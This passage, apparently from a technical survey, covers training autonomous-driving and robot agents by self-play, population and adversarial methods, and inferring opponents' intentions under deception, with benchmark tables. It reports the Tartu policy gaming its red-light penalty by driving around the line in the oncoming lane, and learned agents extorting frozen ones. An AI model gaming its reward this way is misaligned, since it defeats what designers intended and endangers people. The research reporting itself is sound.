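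Each agent earned rewards for reaching its goals and keeping to its lane, and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration and running red lights. The researchers drew the weights separately for each agent, so some agents became cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a rare few would drive against the traffic. An agent could see the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their goals or reward weights.

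Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also wanted a defensive driver whose safety didn't depend on others' cooperation, so they made some agents erratic. Up to 5% of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at arbitrary moments. They excluded these agents' trajectories from the training updates so that the policy would learn to handle erratic driving but not imitate it.

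The policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. CARLA has routes of 1 to 3 km with scripted hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax have scenes of 8 to 14 seconds that start from real recordings. In nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers attribute nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. These are the researchers' own judgements, although they published videos of the incidents.

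The benchmarks cover fewer strategies than their real-world origins suggest. In nuPlan and Waymax, recordings supply the maps and starting positions, but variants of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) control the other cars. CARLA's cars also follow rules. Strong results on these benchmarks show that the policy copes with rule-based drivers it never trained against, which is still an achievement for a method that uses no recordings.

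In a separate test, which produced the paper's best-known number, the policy drove an average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But every vehicle in the test was a copy of the policy, with reward weights that put safety first and less random noise than in training, so the result doesn't estimate how often the policy would crash among unfamiliar drivers.

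### How copies teach reliance on others

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They followed GIGAFLOW's approach in PufferDrive, a fast open-source simulator, using a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. They trained two kinds of network, and both scored well below GIGAFLOW (higher is better):

| Benchmark | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
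|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The comparison is uneven. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained on 630 and 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. GIGAFLOW had also trained on variants of CARLA's maps.

Some of the failures came from the reward. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a colored line across the lane that enters the junction, and crossing the line lowers the reward. The policy learned to avoid the line by driving around it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues found this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, while most of the rest arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. They also gave no reward for stopping at stop signs, and the policy mostly ignored the signs. In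 62% of 117 stop-sign violations it had no one to give way to, in 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

Training a policy among copies of itself produced a different kind of failure. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed down. The policy drove both vehicles, and there were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of cases when the other should have. Hiding the stop line changed who gave way in only one encounter. The copies had an effective way of deciding who goes first, but it apparently didn't depend on the stop line. A policy that has learned that vehicles on the main road usually slow down may pull out in front of a human driver who won't.

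Suppose, for illustration, that cutting in gains 1 point if the other vehicle brakes and loses 20 points if it doesn't. Cutting in then gains points on average whenever the other vehicle brakes more than about 95% of the time. A copy of the policy also loses points in a collision, so it learns to brake, say 99% of the time, and cutting in earns 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 points on average. The more often vehicles cut in, the more practice the copies get at braking, which makes cutting in even safer. If real drivers brake only 80% of the time, the same maneuver loses 3.2 points on average.

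In the Tartu training, driving carefully did little to protect a vehicle from a careless one. In 49% of recorded collisions, at least one vehicle had a collision penalty below 0.1. Such vehicles should appear in only about 19% of random pairs (1 − 0.9²), so pairs that included one collided roughly four times as often as other pairs. The other vehicle's penalty made little difference.

Random rewards alone therefore didn't remove the reliance on cooperation. GIGAFLOW's erratic drivers may have helped by making it risky to count on others to brake, and Sisask and colleagues don't describe any such drivers in their main text. But the two projects also differ in network size and training experience, so nobody can yet tell which difference mattered.

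### Self-play policies in unfamiliar traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play policy in eight kinds of traffic, using 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction. The table compares it with a rule-based planner and a hybrid, which follows the rules when they produce a workable plan and otherwise picks among the self-play policy's top-ranked actions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal.

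| Other traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play copies | 59.5 | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| Aggressive style | 58.4 | 34.0 | 64.0 |
| Normal style | 54.1 | 29.6 | 61.1 |
| Mixture of styles | 51.5 | 24.6 | 56.7 |
| Model trained to imitate humans | 48.5 | 30.4 | 54.1 |
| IDM | 46.7 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| Cautious style | 44.3 | 16.5 | 47.6 |
| Replayed recordings | 38.8 | 20.6 | 41.7 |

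The self-play policy scored highest among copies of itself, and Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to them. The scores alone are weak evidence for this. When the traffic changed from self-play to IDM, the self-play policy's score fell by 22%, but the rule-based planner's score also fell by 17%. That planner had never trained against anyone, so part of the drop must come from IDM traffic being harder to deal with.

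The collision rates are stronger evidence. When the self-play policy drove among copies of itself, its rate of at-fault collisions stayed near zero throughout training. Among IDM vehicles, the rate was about ten times as high and showed no steady improvement over 100 billion steps. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane keeping widened the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues consider GIGAFLOW's random rewards a promising remedy, but they note that the designer then has to tune the distribution of reward weights.

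A policy trained against copies of itself can also be too timid. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, where the car keeps yielding or gets stuck in a deadlock. A car that waits for a gap that a copy would have opened is also relying on other drivers to cooperate.

Wei and colleagues repair such failures by retrying from an earlier state in a different style. During training, the policy estimates how well things are going from each saved state. After a failure, the method returns to the last saved state whose estimate reached a threshold between the highest recent estimate and the estimate at the failure. If those were 0.9 and 0.1, for example, a halfway setting would give a threshold of 0.5. From there, the method replays the scene in five styles from cautious to aggressive. It accepts a retry only if the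 car reaches its goal and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it wouldn't have in the original attempt, or sooner than it would have. The retry must also succeed a second time with fresh random draws. The policy then learns to imitate the accepted retry under its normal settings.

This took one billion extra steps, 1% of the original training, and gave the best scores so far in all eight kinds of traffic. The retries take place among copies, so an assertive retry may succeed because the copies give way. The check on other vehicles would catch a crash but not an emergency stop. However, the gains also hold among replayed recordings, which never give way, so they cannot come only from copies giving way. The traffic with aggressive, normal and cautious styles is a weaker test, because the retries use the same three style settings.

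### Thirty minutes of human driving

Nothing in the reward tells two copies whether to keep left or right. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving it takes to settle such conventions. They first trained a simple imitator τ on a small sample of recordings. Then they trained a policy π by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and minimized

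L = L_PPO + λ E[KL(τ ‖ π)]

L_PPO is the usual self-play loss, with the same kind of clipped update as ASRL's. The second term, weighted by λ, is the KL divergence between the imitator's and the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the situations the policy gets into. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

They tested the policy among replayed human drivers in scenes it hadn't seen. The last row of the table shows a leading imitation model that doesn't use self-play.

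| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days (imitation only) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and the corrected policy did better than the imitation model trained on 52 days of driving, about 2,500 times as much. It waited for others to pass, whereas plain self-play tended to drive through narrow gaps. However, the corrected policy left the road more than twice as often. With only ten minutes of data, total collisions rose.

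Besides the half hour of human data, training uses maps, starting positions and destinations from a large set of real recordings made by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The replayed drivers don't react to the car, so the test shows whether the policy fits in with what people did, but not how people would respond to it.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving instead of a small sample. It adds α log π_ref(a | s) to the policy's reward for each action, where π_ref(a | s) is the reference model's probability of action a in state s. An action with a probability of 50% lowers the reward by 0.7α, and one with a probability of 1% lowers it by 4.6α. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference model. On a standard measure of realism, the policy scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation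 model, and it ran about ten times as fast as that imitation model. Chang and colleagues suggest using such policies as traffic for testing other planners.

The self-play stage in *SPACeR* needs no recorded trajectories for the vehicles it trains, but the reference model has already learned from such trajectories. Cornelisse and colleagues report that it was trained on the full Waymo set of about 500,000 scenes. The two methods apply the KL penalty in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues' version mainly penalizes a policy for actions humans rarely take, while the version with τ first mainly penalizes it for ruling out actions humans often take.

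These results are encouraging in one respect for a designer with no data, because choosing between conventions takes very little information. In the head-on example, a single observed encounter would be enough. Simulation can supply the driving skill, which is probably why so few recordings have such a large effect. The recordings also don't have to show the opponents that the agent will meet, provided those opponents follow the same conventions. The designer may be able to get half an hour of footage from the warehouse lane even if the rival firms share nothing.

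Even a little data can reveal arbitrary conventions, which self-play can't work out by itself. GIGAFLOW used no recordings, but its designers wrote their knowledge of traffic into nine reward terms, such as penalties for driving on the wrong side and for running red lights. In an unfamiliar environment, designers may lack that knowledge as well as data. Recordings also have limits, since footage of ordinary races wouldn't reveal a rival racing team's surprise move, which isn't a convention.

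### Populations of best responses

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generate opponents by asking repeatedly what would work against the policies found so far. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, use it for contests between an attacker and the defender of a computer network. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start with a small pool of policies for each player.
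2. Simulate every pair of policies to estimate its payoffs, and enter them in a table.
3. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture of the policies in its pool.
4. Train one new policy per player as a best response to the other player's mixture.
5. If either new policy improves on its player's mixture, add both to the pools and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both pools start with only rock. The best response is paper, and once it is added, the equilibrium of the game restricted to rock and paper is to always play paper. The best response to that is scissors. With all three moves in the pools, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture, which no policy can beat, so the loop stops. Training against only the latest copy can cycle forever in this game, but PSRO keeps its old policies and has to find a mixture that none of them can beat.

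PSRO is good at finding opponents that exploit the ego agent's habits, even opponents the designer never thought of. If the pallet robot always brakes, the next opponent learns never to brake, and the next pallet robot has to cope with it.

PSRO misses strategies that bring an opponent no benefit. In the head-on example, if both pools start with keeping left, the best response is also to keep left, so the loop stops at once and the robot never meets an opponent that keeps right. PSRO also misses strategies that step 4 fails to find. Any practical amount of trial and error could fail against an opponent like the combination lock from the theory of live interaction.

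A large pool can still lack variety, for example if it contains ten robots that all cut in at slightly different speeds. Lanier and colleagues mention later versions of PSRO that try to make the best responses more diverse. A bonus for being different could produce the robot that keeps right, even though it scores 0 at first. But a bonus can also reward differences that don't matter, such as weaving slightly within a lane, so the designer still has to decide which ones do.

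### Adversaries trained to cause failures

An adversary earns its reward when the ego agent fails. Wei and colleagues mention two recent driving methods that adapt a planner to traffic trained this way. Adversaries can produce failures faster than random sampling. If a policy crashes in one of 100,000 random encounters, random sampling needs about that many to produce one crash, while an adversary can learn to create the situation that causes it.

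Once an adversary has found one reliable weakness in the ego agent, training gives it little incentive to find others, so a single adversary may cover very few strategies. It also won't behave like opponents who cause trouble by accident or by being too polite, unless that is the easiest way to make the ego agent fail.

The main objection to adversaries is that they are unrealistically hostile. If an adversary is rewarded for any collision, its easiest method is to ram the ego agent while it's standing still, and no policy can learn anything useful from that. A milder case arose in GIGAFLOW's test on CARLA, where 20% of the recorded infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and didn't react to the car's attempts to avoid them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a driver could prevent these collisions only by overfitting drastically to that scenario. A pallet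 robot trained against adversaries that ram it would probably learn to stay out of the lane.

Designers can address this by limiting what the adversary is rewarded for. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher policy learns to create "challenging yet solvable" scenarios for a student. For example, the adversary's reward could be the ego agent's crash rate minus that of a competent reference driver in the same scene. If both always crash because the adversary rams them, the reward is zero. If the ego agent crashes 60% of the time and the reference driver 5%, the reward is 0.55. Wei and colleagues' method has a similar effect, since it learns from a failure only when some other style of driving would have avoided it.

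This reply deals with impossible situations, but the solvable ones that remain can still be unlikely. A policy can learn to handle a driver who brakes for no reason at every junction, for example, but such drivers are very rare. Designers can limit how often the policy meets such behavior, as GIGAFLOW does with its erratic drivers, or use adversaries only to find faults, not to train the policy. The reference driver is also a weakness, because any scene it can't handle counts as unsolvable, even if a better driver could handle it. The objection is much weaker in racing, where rivals do gain from one's mistakes.

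### Measuring which strategies are covered

The number of parameter draws or policies in a pool is a poor measure of coverage, as the penalties in Tartu showed. Testing against held-out opponents is more informative, and the worst result matters more than the average. The self-play policy in Distelzweig and colleagues' table averages 50.2 over the eight kinds of traffic, but only 38.8 among replayed drivers. Like training, though, held-out tests are limited by the researchers' choice of opponents.

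Exploitability looks for opponents that nobody chose. Lanier and colleagues use a version for general-sum games. Let D and A be the tables of payoffs to the defender and the attacker, each with that player's own policies as rows, and let p and q be their mixtures. Then

ε = max{ maxᵢ (Dq)ᵢ − pᵀDq, maxⱼ (Ap)ⱼ − qᵀAp }

This is the most that either player could gain by switching to a single policy in its pool. An evaluator can go beyond the pool by training a new opponent against the finished policy. That opponent's gain is a lower bound on the true exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might gain more.

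Low exploitability doesn't guarantee good coverage. Two robots that both keep left have an exploitability of zero, even though either would do badly against one that keeps right. In a general-sum game, low exploitability means that neither player could gain much by changing its own strategy. A player could still lose a lot if the other one changed, which matters more for safety.

Lanier and colleagues study another kind of coverage, namely how many entries of the payoff table someone has actually simulated. Each entry takes many simulator runs, and pools of 20 policies per player have 400 entries. They show that it's enough to simulate every policy against those that the other player's equilibrium mixture uses. With n_D and n_A policies in the pools, of which the mixtures use s_D and s_A, the number of entries is

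n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

With pools of 20 policies and mixtures of three, the count is 111 pairings instead of 400. With pools of ten and an equilibrium that uses one policy per player, it is 19 instead of 100, the same as for unilateral concentration in recorded data.

An error in a payoff matters only in proportion to how often the opponent plays the policy concerned. Suppose that payoffs run from 0 to 1, and that the only error is a defender payoff that is off by 0.5, against an attack that the attacker's mixture uses 2% of the time. The standard bound on the defender's regret, the most it could gain by switching policy, is twice the largest error. That gives 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. Lanier and colleagues' bound weights the error by 2% before doubling it, which gives 0.02. On three synthetic games, their bounds were four to six times tighter than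 the standard one.

The sampling method predicts the missing payoffs from those already simulated, then simulates the entries that matter most to the equilibrium and whose predictions are least certain. In two simulators of network defense, it gave the least exploitable equilibria at the smallest budgets. It must also simulate some entries at random, because two policies can have very different payoffs even when the prediction model represents them as similar. The method covers only policies already in the pools. Simulating every entry would not reveal an attack that PSRO never generated, because that attack has no row or column in the table.

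## Inferring intentions from behaviour that may be deceptive

An agent trained against many kinds of opponent must still infer which kind it is facing. It usually does this by keeping a belief, a probability distribution over the opponent's possible types, and updating it as the opponent acts. This works if the opponent behaves naturally, but an opponent can choose its actions to create a false belief.

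### Updating a belief over types

Let b(θ) be the current probability that the opponent is of type θ. After the opponent takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

b′(θ) = P(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ P(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

Here P(a | s, θ) is the probability that an opponent of type θ takes that action, and the sum runs over all types θ′.

Suppose a driver approaching a junction is either yielding or pressing. In each time step, a yielding driver accelerates with probability 0.2 and a pressing driver with probability 0.7. The ego car starts with even odds, and the driver then goes three steps without accelerating.

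| Steps without acceleration | Probability if yielding | Probability if pressing | Belief in "yielding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.027 | 0.95 |

It would now take three accelerations in a row to bring the belief back below one half.

The 0.95 is accurate only if the two probabilities behind it are, and a designer without records has to guess them or take them from simulated drivers. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a driver who isn't accelerating now will rarely start in the next step, whatever their type, so the right figure may be closer to the 0.73 reached after one step. And the belief gives no probability to a type that isn't on the list, such as a driver looking at a phone.

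### A cheap bluff

A pressing driver can produce the same three steps on purpose. If the driver wants to speed up from 10 to 12 m/s, starting 0.3 seconds late leaves them 0.6 m behind where they would have been, a delay of 0.05 seconds at the final speed. The ego car now estimates a 95% probability that the driver will yield, so it pulls out, and the driver accelerates.

The designer could allow for bluffing in the probabilities. If one pressing driver in ten always holds back for three steps, the belief in "yielding" after those steps is about 0.80 instead of 0.95, so the estimated risk is four times as high. If all pressing drivers hold back, the belief falls to 0.34. Holding back is then evidence of pressing, because yielding drivers sometimes accelerate during those steps and bluffers never do. The ego car cannot determine from the three steps alone which of these calculations to use.

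Most drivers at a junction have little reason to bluff in this way because it risks a crash. They gain more from the opposite bluff. A yielding driver who accelerates for three steps looks 98% likely to be pressing, so the ego car waits. This delays the ego car but doesn't endanger it. The dangerous bluff is more plausible in a race, where a driver can lure a rival into an overtaking move and then block it.

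### Learning what distinguishes opponents

A designer can let a neural network learn which differences between opponents matter instead of listing opponent types by hand. ASRL's observation encoder does this implicitly. Hong, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems*, explicitly trained their network, DPIQN, to predict the opponent's next action while it learned the value of its own actions. DPIQN makes this prediction from a vector they call "policy features", which it also uses to estimate the value of its own actions.

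Training minimized λL_Q + L_PI, where L_Q is the error in the values, L_PI is the error in the predictions, and λ = 1/√L_PI. With five possible actions, random guessing gives L_PI = ln 5 ≈ 1.6 and λ ≈ 0.8. When L_PI falls to 0.04, λ rises to 5, so training shifts from predicting the opponent to choosing the network's own actions.

Hong and colleagues tested DPIQN in a soccer game on a small grid, where a win scored 1 and a loss −1. The rule-based opponent played each game in either an attacking or a defensive mode. After training against both modes, DPIQN averaged 0.999, and an ordinary network averaged −0.063. An ordinary network trained only against defensive opponents lost every game to attacking ones. When the opponent switched modes at random every 4 to 10 steps, which never happened in training, DPIQN still averaged 0.909, and a version with a longer memory averaged 0.947.

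Inference may explain less of this success than it seems. In a separate comparison, DPIQN without the prediction task reached the same average reward in training, but more slowly. The switching opponents also used the two modes that DPIQN had already encountered.

DPIQN needs the opponent's true actions as training labels. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, did without them. In their method, SILI, an encoder turns the record of one encounter into a short vector z, and a decoder uses z to predict the states and rewards of the next encounter. The vector therefore has to capture whatever it is about the opponent that affects the outcome. SILI also rewards the ego agent for keeping the opponent's strategy steady:

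R = (1 − β) R_task − β d(zʲ, zʲ⁻¹)

where d is the distance between the vectors for two consecutive encounters and β sets the importance of stability.

In one task, a fast ego car passes a slower car just before a hazard in the middle of three lanes. If the ego car moves to the left lane early enough, the other driver keeps right the next time. Otherwise, the other driver tries to cut off the ego car in the lane the ego car last used. Among the methods compared, only SILI learned to avoid all collisions.

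Wang and colleagues generally assume that the opponent keeps one strategy throughout an encounter and changes it only between encounters. The driver who holds back for three steps and then accelerates breaks this assumption. A rival could also behave consistently for many encounters, earning the ego agent its full stability reward, and then act against the agent in the next one.

### Inference from context

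*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) uses sequence models without a separate encoder. These networks process the history of a game so far, as a language model processes a text, and can adapt to an opponent during the game without changing their weights.

Their agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of its training games, an agent faced another learning agent. In the other half, it faced a simple player with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. No label identified the opponent, so the agent had to infer its strategy from its moves.

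Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with one another under both learning algorithms tested. Agents ended up defecting if Weis and colleagues told them at the start whom they were facing, or trained them only against other learners. The need to infer the opponent's strategy therefore seems essential to the result.

Three further experiments suggest why. An agent trained only against simple players learned to recognize an opponent's strategy and switch to the best response within a single game. Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for it, while taking most of the gains. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

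Suppose that two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. An extortioner might defect in 4 of every 11 rounds against a player who always cooperates, averaging 3.7 points per round while its victim averages 1.9. If the victim's only alternative is permanent mutual defection at 1 point per round, it does better to keep cooperating.

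Opponents can therefore train an agent that infers their strategies and plays a best response. Cooperation emerged when both sides kept learning. But a rival firm that bought a pallet robot and trained its own fleet against it would recreate the second experiment, in which the victim had stopped learning. The rival's robots might learn to give way just often enough to keep the pallet robot waiting the rest of the time.

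### Probing

Some types of agent behave identically until something prompts them to react, so the ego agent can't tell them apart before then by watching. It can instead probe, choosing an action partly to learn the other agent's type from its response.

Ghiya, Azeez and Miller (2019), in *Agent Probing Interaction Policies*, trained an agent to probe an opponent in a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles. The opponent was either a predator that moved towards the agent or prey that moved away. It reacted only when the agent was in the same row or column with nothing in between. After 20 steps, a second network had to identify the opponent's type, and the agent's reward depended on how well that network did. The agent learned to move into the opponent's line of sight. When the agent moved at random, the second network could only guess.

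Another experiment used up to nine types of opponent, some of which acted partly at random. These were much harder to identify, and longer observation seemed to make this worse. Extra evidence cannot hurt an ideal Bayesian observer, so the problem probably lies in how the network learned.

A probe is worthwhile only if the information it provides raises the average score by more than the probe itself lowers it. In the earlier example, cutting in gains 1 point if the other robot brakes and loses 20 if it doesn't, so if the other robot brakes 95% of the time, cutting in loses 0.05 points on average. Suppose the pallet robot can first edge towards the lane, which loses 0.1 points through delay but reveals for certain whether the other robot will brake. It then enters only when that is safe and averages 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 points.

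This gain disappears if the probe itself causes a collision 5% of the time, because that subtracts another point, which is more than the whole gain. It also disappears if pressing robots learn to brake for the probe but not for the real entry. The probe then provides no information, and a robot that trusts the response will drive into a collision.

Ghiya and colleagues discuss the danger of probing other agents to infer their intentions. For example, the easiest way to find out whether another driver is distracted is to drive straight at them and see whether they swerve. Their own agent ignores the danger of walking into a predator's view because its reward depends only on identifying the opponent. They suggest penalizing dangerous probes but leave a practical solution to future work.

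### A game with a hidden objective

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its actions, usually on the assumption that the agent isn't hiding them. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In its zero-sum game, only one player, the attacker, knows the reward function. At the start, the attacker's objective θ is drawn at random from a list, with probabilities that both players know. Both then see the state and each other's actions, but not the rewards. The defender has to infer the objective while trying to keep the attacker's total reward low.

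The defender can't simply use Bayes' rule, because that requires knowing P(a | s, θ), the attacker's strategy, which the attacker does not disclose. The bluffing driver posed the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues use an auxiliary game, called the dual game, in which the attacker chooses its own objective and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender keeps one number for each possible objective, initially the bonus for that objective, and updates the numbers using the attacker's observed actions and the new state. These numbers replace a belief about the attacker's objective, and the defender can update them without knowing the attacker's strategy. The defender's optimal strategy in the dual game is also optimal in the original game.

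Learning during play can be better than relying on old records. For example, a thief visits either a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds, and a guard chooses which one to protect. A visit is worth θ to the thief at the museum and 1 − θ at the gallery, or half as much if the guard is there. In the old records, the thief has θ = 1/3 and prefers the gallery, but the thief now has θ = 2/3 and prefers the museum. A guard who trusts the records protects the gallery twice, so the thief visits the museum twice and collects 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3.

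A guard without records tosses a coin in the first round to decide which site to protect. The thief goes to the museum and averages 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. The guard infers that the thief prefers the museum and protects it in the second round, when the thief gets 1/3, for an average total of 5/6.

However, this guard assumes that the thief's first move is honest, which the thief can exploit. If the thief visits the gallery first, it averages only 1/4 on that visit, but the guard then protects the gallery and the thief takes 2/3 from the unguarded museum. The total is 11/12, slightly more than the thief would earn by being honest. If the guard knows that θ is either 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, the thief's best plan is to choose the first target by tossing a coin, so that the guard learns nothing from the choice. The thief then averages 7/8. Deception helps the thief, but far less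 than the guard's misplaced trust in old records does.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated attacks on computer networks with 6 to 10 nodes, in which the attacker had one of ten objectives. The attacker earned less against their defender than against one that relied on an objective inferred from past attacks. The attacker's past objective generally differed from its current one, so the comparison favored their method.

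They attribute the advantage to the fact that an attacker can deceive only for so long before it has to pursue its real goal. This is reassuring when the goal takes several steps, as in a network attack, but less so for the pallet robot, because the action that reveals a pressing robot's type may also cause the collision. The method also needs a list of possible objectives and their probabilities, and it assumes completely opposed interests, whereas the robots all want to avoid damage.

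Inferring intentions is easier when recordings are available. Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, first learn how each agent moves when others are ignored, then fit a shared loss function that explains how the agents adjust to one another. From fifty recorded trials with five simulated agents, the method learned a policy close to the one that generated the recordings. But all five agents used the same planning method and had no reason to mislead anyone.

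### Guarding against every permitted action

A designer can avoid inferring an opponent's intentions by assuming the worst. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the states from which the ego agent can reach its goal safely whatever the opponent does. It requires a model of the physics and the opponent's physical limits, but no records of the opponent's behaviour.

Let h(s) ≥ 0 mean that state s is safe, as before, and let ℓ(s) ≥ 0 mean that the ego agent has reached its goal. The method looks for a function V that satisfies

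V(s) = min{ h(s), max{ ℓ(s), maxₐ minₒ V(s′) } }

where a is the ego agent's action, o is the opponent's, and s′ is the state they lead to. (The full version also includes disturbances such as wind.) The innermost part lets the ego agent choose its best action and the opponent the most damaging reply. The term ℓ(s) ends the game well if the ego agent has already arrived, and h(s) makes V negative if it has already failed. If V(s) ≥ 0, the ego agent has a strategy that gets it to the goal without leaving the safe set.

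*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2023) uses the example of a car approaching someone crossing the road. From a distance, the car can't tell whether this is a pedestrian, who can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s but only in one direction. If the car needs 1.5 seconds to get past, a pedestrian could cover 3 m in that time and a Segway rider 12 m. To guard against both, the car needs 12 m of free space, which an ordinary two-lane road does not have, so it waits.

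Computation also limits the method. Solving the equation on a grid with 50 points per variable requires about 310 million points for five variables and 16 billion for six. Hu and colleagues note that the method has traditionally been unworkable beyond about five continuous variables.

### Adding the belief to the state

The car that plans for the worst case waits because it ignores how much it will learn in the next second. Other methods err by planning as if their current belief were final. Hu and colleagues instead treat the belief b as part of the state, so their analysis accounts for how each opponent action both moves the opponent and changes b.

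They then limit the opponent to actions that are plausible in light of its past behavior. An action counts as plausible if it is available to at least one type whose current probability is ε or more. With U(s, b) for the set of plausible actions, the equation becomes

V(s, b) = min{ h(s), max{ ℓ(s), maxₐ min over o in U(s, b) of V(s′, b′) } }

where b′ is the updated belief. The opponent still picks the most damaging action in the set, and it may act harmlessly now to shape b and do damage later. The resulting strategy is meant to be safe against this kind of manipulation.

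In the junction example, suppose that both types sometimes accelerate gently, but only pressing drivers accelerate hard. After three steps without acceleration, the belief in "pressing" is 0.05, so with ε = 0.2 the analysis leaves out hard acceleration. A bluffing driver would have to accelerate gently twice, raising the belief to 0.16 and then 0.39, before the analysis included hard acceleration again. The ego car can therefore enter if those two steps would give it enough time to get clear.

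Lowering ε makes the car more cautious. With ε = 0.04, it would still guard against hard acceleration after the three steps. At ε = 0, every type on the list counts, whatever the belief, and the method becomes pure worst-case reachability.

The same equation also covers probing, because it includes both the information an action yields and the danger it creates. In one simulated run, the person in the road alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for over four seconds to hide their type. The car then steered left, and the person responded by moving in the direction that a Segway could not. This showed that the person was a pedestrian, who couldn't come back fast enough to block the car, so the car turned right and passed in front.

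The guarantee depends entirely on the plausibility assumption. A driver can physically accelerate hard while the robot's belief in "pressing" is still 0.05. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction reflects the quality of the robot's inference, not a limit on what the opponent can do.

### Results with honest and deceptive opponents

Hu and colleagues first tested a simplified version of the road crossing that they could solve on a grid. They compared their policy with three others: one that plans only for the most likely type, one (the contingency policy) that permanently discards unlikely types, and one that guards against all types. They ran each policy through 1,000 simulated crossings, with ε = 0.2. For the results in the lower half of the table, the person could also take actions that belonged only to types with a probability as low as 0.05.

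| | Most likely type | Contingency | Worst case | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, assumption holds | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Average time, assumption holds | 4.5 s | 5.2 s | 6.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Failures, assumption broken | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Average time, assumption broken | 4.5 s | 5.1 s | 6.3 s | 4.8 s |

When the assumption held, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the worst-case policy and nearly as fast as the most optimistic one, but it was hardly safer than the contingency policy when the assumption failed.

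The full version adds nine possible destinations for the person and has 18 variables, too many to solve on a grid. Hu and colleagues therefore approximated the solution with reinforcement learning, training the car against an adversary. In the next table, the first number is the share of crossings that failed, and the second is the share that either failed or were not completed within ten seconds.

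| Opponent | Most likely type | Contingency | Worst case | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, assumption holds | 40.7% / 40.7% | 31.2% / 39.5% | 22.3% / 84.6% | 5.7% / 5.9% |
| Deceptive, assumption broken | 62.5% / 62.5% | 51.3% / 53.6% | 8.1% / 84.4% | 36.4% / 36.4% |
| Hostile, but ignores the car's belief | 5.2% / 5.2% | 1.5% / 2.3% | 7.4% / 81.2% | 1% / 1.5% |
| Heads for a destination, with some noise | 10.3% / 10.3% | 6% / 14.5% | 5.2% / 54.5% | 0.5% / 0.7% |

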